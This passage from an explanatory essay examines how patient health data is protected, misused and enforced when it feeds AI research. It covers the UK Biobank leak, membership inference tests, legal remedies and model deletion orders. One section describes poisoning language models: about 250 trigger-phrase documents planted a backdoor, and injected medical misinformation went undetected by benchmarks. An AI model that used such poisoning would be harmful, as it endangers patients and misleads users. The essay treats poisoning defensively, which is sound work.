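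Access logs record who opened which file and when, which matters because many snoopers are staff with a valid password. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, had received over 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations by mid-November, according to its *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026). Some staff had looked up people they knew. The figure includes only cases that organisations noticed and reported. Logs reveal misuse only if somebody checks them, for example by comparing the files a receptionist opened with the appointment book.

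A secure research environment keeps the data on the holder's computers and lets researchers take away only their results. In the usual version, a researcher logs in, works with the records and asks to export a table or graph. Before approving the export, a checker looks for anything that describes individuals, such as a table with one row per patient. In a stricter version, such as OpenSAFELY in England, researchers submit code that runs on the data and do not handle patients' records directly.

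This arrangement works less well for training an AI model, because nobody can check billions of weights by eye for traces of the notes. It is safer to keep the model inside the environment too and let doctors send it questions.

A secure environment also cannot ensure that a use is legitimate. Researchers trained Foresight, a model that predicts patients' future health, inside NHS England's environment. The work paused in 2025 after doctors' organisations complained that they had not known about this use of GP records collected for COVID-19 research. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential complains that the main body behind the project has faced no consequences.

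### UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a charity that holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers, who joined between 2006 and 2010. They agreed that researchers anywhere, including in companies, could use the data for health research in the public interest. Rocher and Morley say in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that more than 22,000 researchers have used the data.

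UK Biobank (2026) explains the approval process in a report by an oversight committee of its board. An institution must have a record of health research and must not be in a country under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background and whether the project is health research in the public interest. The institution then signs a contract that forbids it to pass on the data. It also files annual reports and returns its results.

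Until 2024 most researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data. UK Biobank then moved new projects to an online platform and blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers could still download their results, but nobody checked those files first, so someone could alter a table of participants' records and export it as an analysis. In *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), medConfidential pointed out the apparent lack of such checks a month before the problem became public.

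#### Disputes before the sale

In 2024, members of a group promoting racist pseudoscience were filmed claiming to have UK Biobank data. UK Biobank replied that the group's statements were unreliable and that it does not allow such research. In 2025, intelligence officials raised concerns after one in five successful applications came from China.

The Guardian reported in March 2026 that researchers had repeatedly uploaded UK Biobank participants' data by accident when publishing their code on GitHub. UK Biobank had sent at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for over 400,000 people, and the newspaper identified a volunteer from just two facts.

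Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants that the charity searched for such files every day and saw no "cause for any concern". He pointed out that the volunteer had given the Guardian the facts herself. That is a weak defence, because a former partner or an employer might know the same facts without asking her. Collins also had no evidence that anyone had been identified against their will, but someone who identified a participant that way would have little reason to report it.

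#### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that somebody was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity's own monitoring had missed the listings. Staff found three that seemed to offer participants' records, and a British minister said at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers, DW reported. The data did not include names or addresses. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

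Analysts traced the data by matching coded identifiers in the sellers' screenshots and samples with those UK Biobank had supplied to particular projects. Two institutions then said that a postgraduate and a temporary employee had used registered colleagues' accounts. In the third case, a screenshot matched one hospital's project but the dataset matched another's, and there is still no clear explanation. UK Biobank could use the identifiers to trace data to a project, but it had to rely on the institutions to say who had used the accounts. A seller who removed the identifiers would have been harder to trace.

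UK Biobank closed the platform, banned the institutions it held responsible and informed its regulators. It also wrote to about 425,000 participants, though many had already heard from the media. By 22 May, 158 had confirmed they were withdrawing, about one in 2,700. The low number may reflect support for the research, but withdrawing also does little about data that has already left UK Biobank's control.

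The committee made nine recommendations, including output checks, a dedicated security team and audits of deletion, and UK Biobank promised to carry out all of them. Around 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted earlier downloads. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Rocher noted that audits come too late for data that is already online. The committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce those records.

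The investigating committee was frank about failures but only partly independent. Three of its five members sat on UK Biobank's board and the other two on another UK Biobank committee, although an outside risk expert advised them. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) use the case in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* to argue that oversight must continue after approval, and that institutions must be accountable for what audit logs show.

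In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Collins planned a phased reopening from September, at first without downloads. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), an outside firm had confirmed the platform's security by 22 October, but UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval. In *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, the University of Manchester invites researchers to a 16 December briefing on the staged reopening.

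### Can a test show what a model was trained on?

If the laboratory denied using the notes, outsiders could try a membership inference test, which estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original method. Researchers train several imitation models, some with the text and some without, and learn how the two groups respond to it. They then check which group the suspect model resembles. Simpler tests check whether the model gives the text an unusually high probability.

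These tests get weaker as models grow and see each text fewer times. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) evaluated them mainly on OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, so the results could be checked. The best test had an AUC of 0.68, which means it would score a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text from outside the training data about 68% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

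Some earlier tests may have looked better than they were because many benchmarks used older documents as the training texts and newer ones for comparison. A test could therefore succeed by recognising old text. *OLMo-Detect* matched the two groups more carefully.

A test that finds little evidence that data was used in training does not clear the laboratory either. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares training runs that are identical except for a few substituted documents, and warns that a weak test may miss evidence that exists. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues for replacing the usual measures of how well these tests work. When a test is used to accuse a laboratory, its false-alarm rate matters more than its average performance.

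Testing many records together gives stronger evidence than testing one. Suppose a test flags 20% of notes that a model trained on and 5% of those it didn't. A flag on Inês's note alone would prove little. But if the clinic had randomly withheld 400 of its 4,000 notes, and the test flagged about 720 of the 3,600 shared notes and only 20 of the 400 withheld, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The clinic would have to choose the 400 before it shared anything.

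It could also plant invented patients, much like the secret signatures that Chan and colleagues suggested. Each would have a reference code chosen at random from 1,000 possibilities. If the model gave the planted code a higher probability than the other 999, the chance of a coincidence would be one in 1,000. For three invented patients it would be

(1/1,000)³ = one in a billion.

However, the model might not memorise a code it saw only once. Invented patients could also distort honest research. If the clinic told researchers which ones to ignore, a dishonest laboratory could remove them.

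Many of these tests fail if the host hides the model's probabilities. An auditor with the right to inspect the laboratory's files would usually get a better answer than any of the tests can give.

### False and malicious contributions

Contributors can also cause harm. Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on data that included documents with a secret trigger phrase followed by nonsense. About 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce nonsense whenever the phrase appeared in its input, even for the largest model, where they made up only 0.00016% of the training text. This behaviour was simple and fairly harmless, so the result does not show that 250 documents could produce more complicated behaviour.

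Medical errors are a more realistic danger for the asthma model. Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful statements but scored as well on standard medical tests as models trained on the original data, so the laboratory might not notice the problem.

One person could easily write 250 conversations for a chatbot that does not require an account. Preventing this requires knowing that they all came from the same person, which anonymity hides. The random codes that would help patients to withdraw could also help here, because the laboratory could limit contributions per code without learning any names. If the clinic destroyed the list linking codes to names, patients would be more anonymous, but the clinic could not stop a bad contributor from getting a new code.

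Checking the content also has drawbacks. Human reviewers would have to read private notes, and software that rejects unusual records might discard those of a patient with a rare disease. The laboratory could hold new contributions for a month, test a small model with and without each batch, and investigate any batch that changed the model's answers strangely.

Some false contributions are not malicious. Turchin, for example, put false facts in his own files to protect himself. Checking identity matters even more with AI copies, because somebody could donate a copy of a former partner. The person copied should have to confirm the donation, as well as the person uploading the files.

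### Remedies and their limits

Inês can complain to a data protection authority for free, and the authority can inspect records that she can't see. It can order an organisation to stop using data, delete it or pay a fine. But the authority may take years to act, and it has little power over an individual seller in another country. A large fine would also take money from the charity that contributors wanted to support.

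Ethics bodies can also put pressure on data holders by refusing to renew their approval. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, UK Biobank's ethics approval depends on its vetting of researchers. The approval was due for review in April 2026, but UK Biobank got a six-month extension. Refusing to renew it would be a powerful sanction, but it would also penalise every project that had followed the rules.

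A contract claim is more precise, but patients would normally have to leave it to their representative. UK Biobank can audit and ban institutions that break its contract. A ban deters a hospital that wants more data, but not a temporary employee who already has a copy. If the charity sued for money, it would have to prove what the breach had cost, so a contract that sets a reasonable sum in advance would be easier to enforce.

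EU law also gives people a right to compensation. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that the person must have suffered damage from a breach, but that the damage need not be serious. A well-founded fear that somebody will misuse the data can count as damage. Inês might still spend more on a lawyer than she won.

Collective actions spread that cost, but they are poorly suited to privacy cases. In Britain, Andrew Prismall sued Google and its AI company DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose records a London hospital trust had shared. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024. Everyone in this type of action must have the same interest, so the court considered the weakest claim that any member might have, and some records revealed very little. Since 2023, EU rules have let approved organisations sue on behalf of groups, but somebody still has to fund the case.

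Even when a group claim succeeds, the compensation may depend on the fortunes of the company that wronged the group. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition service from online photos, could not afford a large payment. In 2025 a US judge approved a settlement that instead gave the people in the photos a claim worth 23% of the company, so they will receive more if its business does well.

#### Orders to delete a model

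People usually trace model deletion orders to the case of Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had misled customers about face recognition, used their photos to develop it, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a settlement finalised in 2021, Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had built with them. The FTC had used similar wording against Cambridge Analytica in 2019, but that company had already collapsed.

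The FTC has since obtained such orders against WW (formerly Weight Watchers) over a children's diet app, Amazon's Ring over customers' home videos, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition that wrongly identified shoppers as thieves. All three companies settled, so the cases did little to test the remedy's limits in court. None of the cases involved a large general-purpose language model.

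The threat of having to delete a model is useful because a company that must delete only the data keeps most of what it gained. Making the company pay as well may not change that. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and had to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy its models.

Deleting a model has serious drawbacks in public-interest AI. If the laboratory had permission for 3,999 patients' notes but used one more without permission, destroying the asthma model would harm everyone who relied on it. Retraining it without that note would be fairer. No order can recall published weights. The FTC's general powers do not cover most non-profits, so a state attorney general would probably have to act against an American charity. In the EU, data protection authorities can order erasure, and the EDPB accepts that this can include erasing a whole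 model.

### Who pays for enforcement?

UK Biobank estimated that checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. If each cost £50,000 a year, the annual bill would be about £4 million, or £180 for each of its 22,000 researchers. UK Biobank has instead been developing an automated system, which should be ready in 2027.

UK Biobank had known for some time that it needed output checks. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would stay off the platform until it had them. NHS England could insist on this because it controlled records that UK Biobank wanted. The volunteers had already handed over their data, which stayed on the platform without these checks.

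Because of the delay, researchers lost access for about half a year, and students missed deadlines for work unrelated to the sale. Louise Thomas, a professor who uses the data, suggested to the Science Media Centre that the institutions that broke the rules should perhaps pay for the new checks. That would be fair, but a charity can't budget around money it might win from a foreign hospital.

It would be easier to collect the money in advance. The asthma cooperative could charge each recipient a fee for checking and hold a deposit until an auditor confirmed that the recipient had deleted the notes. If UK Biobank had held £5,000 from each of the 700 institutions that have not confirmed deletion, it would have £3.5 million to spend on pursuing them. Deposits would exclude some poorer researchers unless a funder paid for them.

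The cooperative has far fewer researchers to share the cost. One checker at €50,000 a year would cost ten projects €5,000 each. Several small schemes could share a secure environment and an auditor, and funders could reserve part of every grant for enforcement. The auditor should report to the patients as well as to the laboratory, and the enforcement money should be kept in a separate account, because the laboratory itself might break the rules. If nobody will pay for this, the cooperative should approve only as many projects as it can afford to check.
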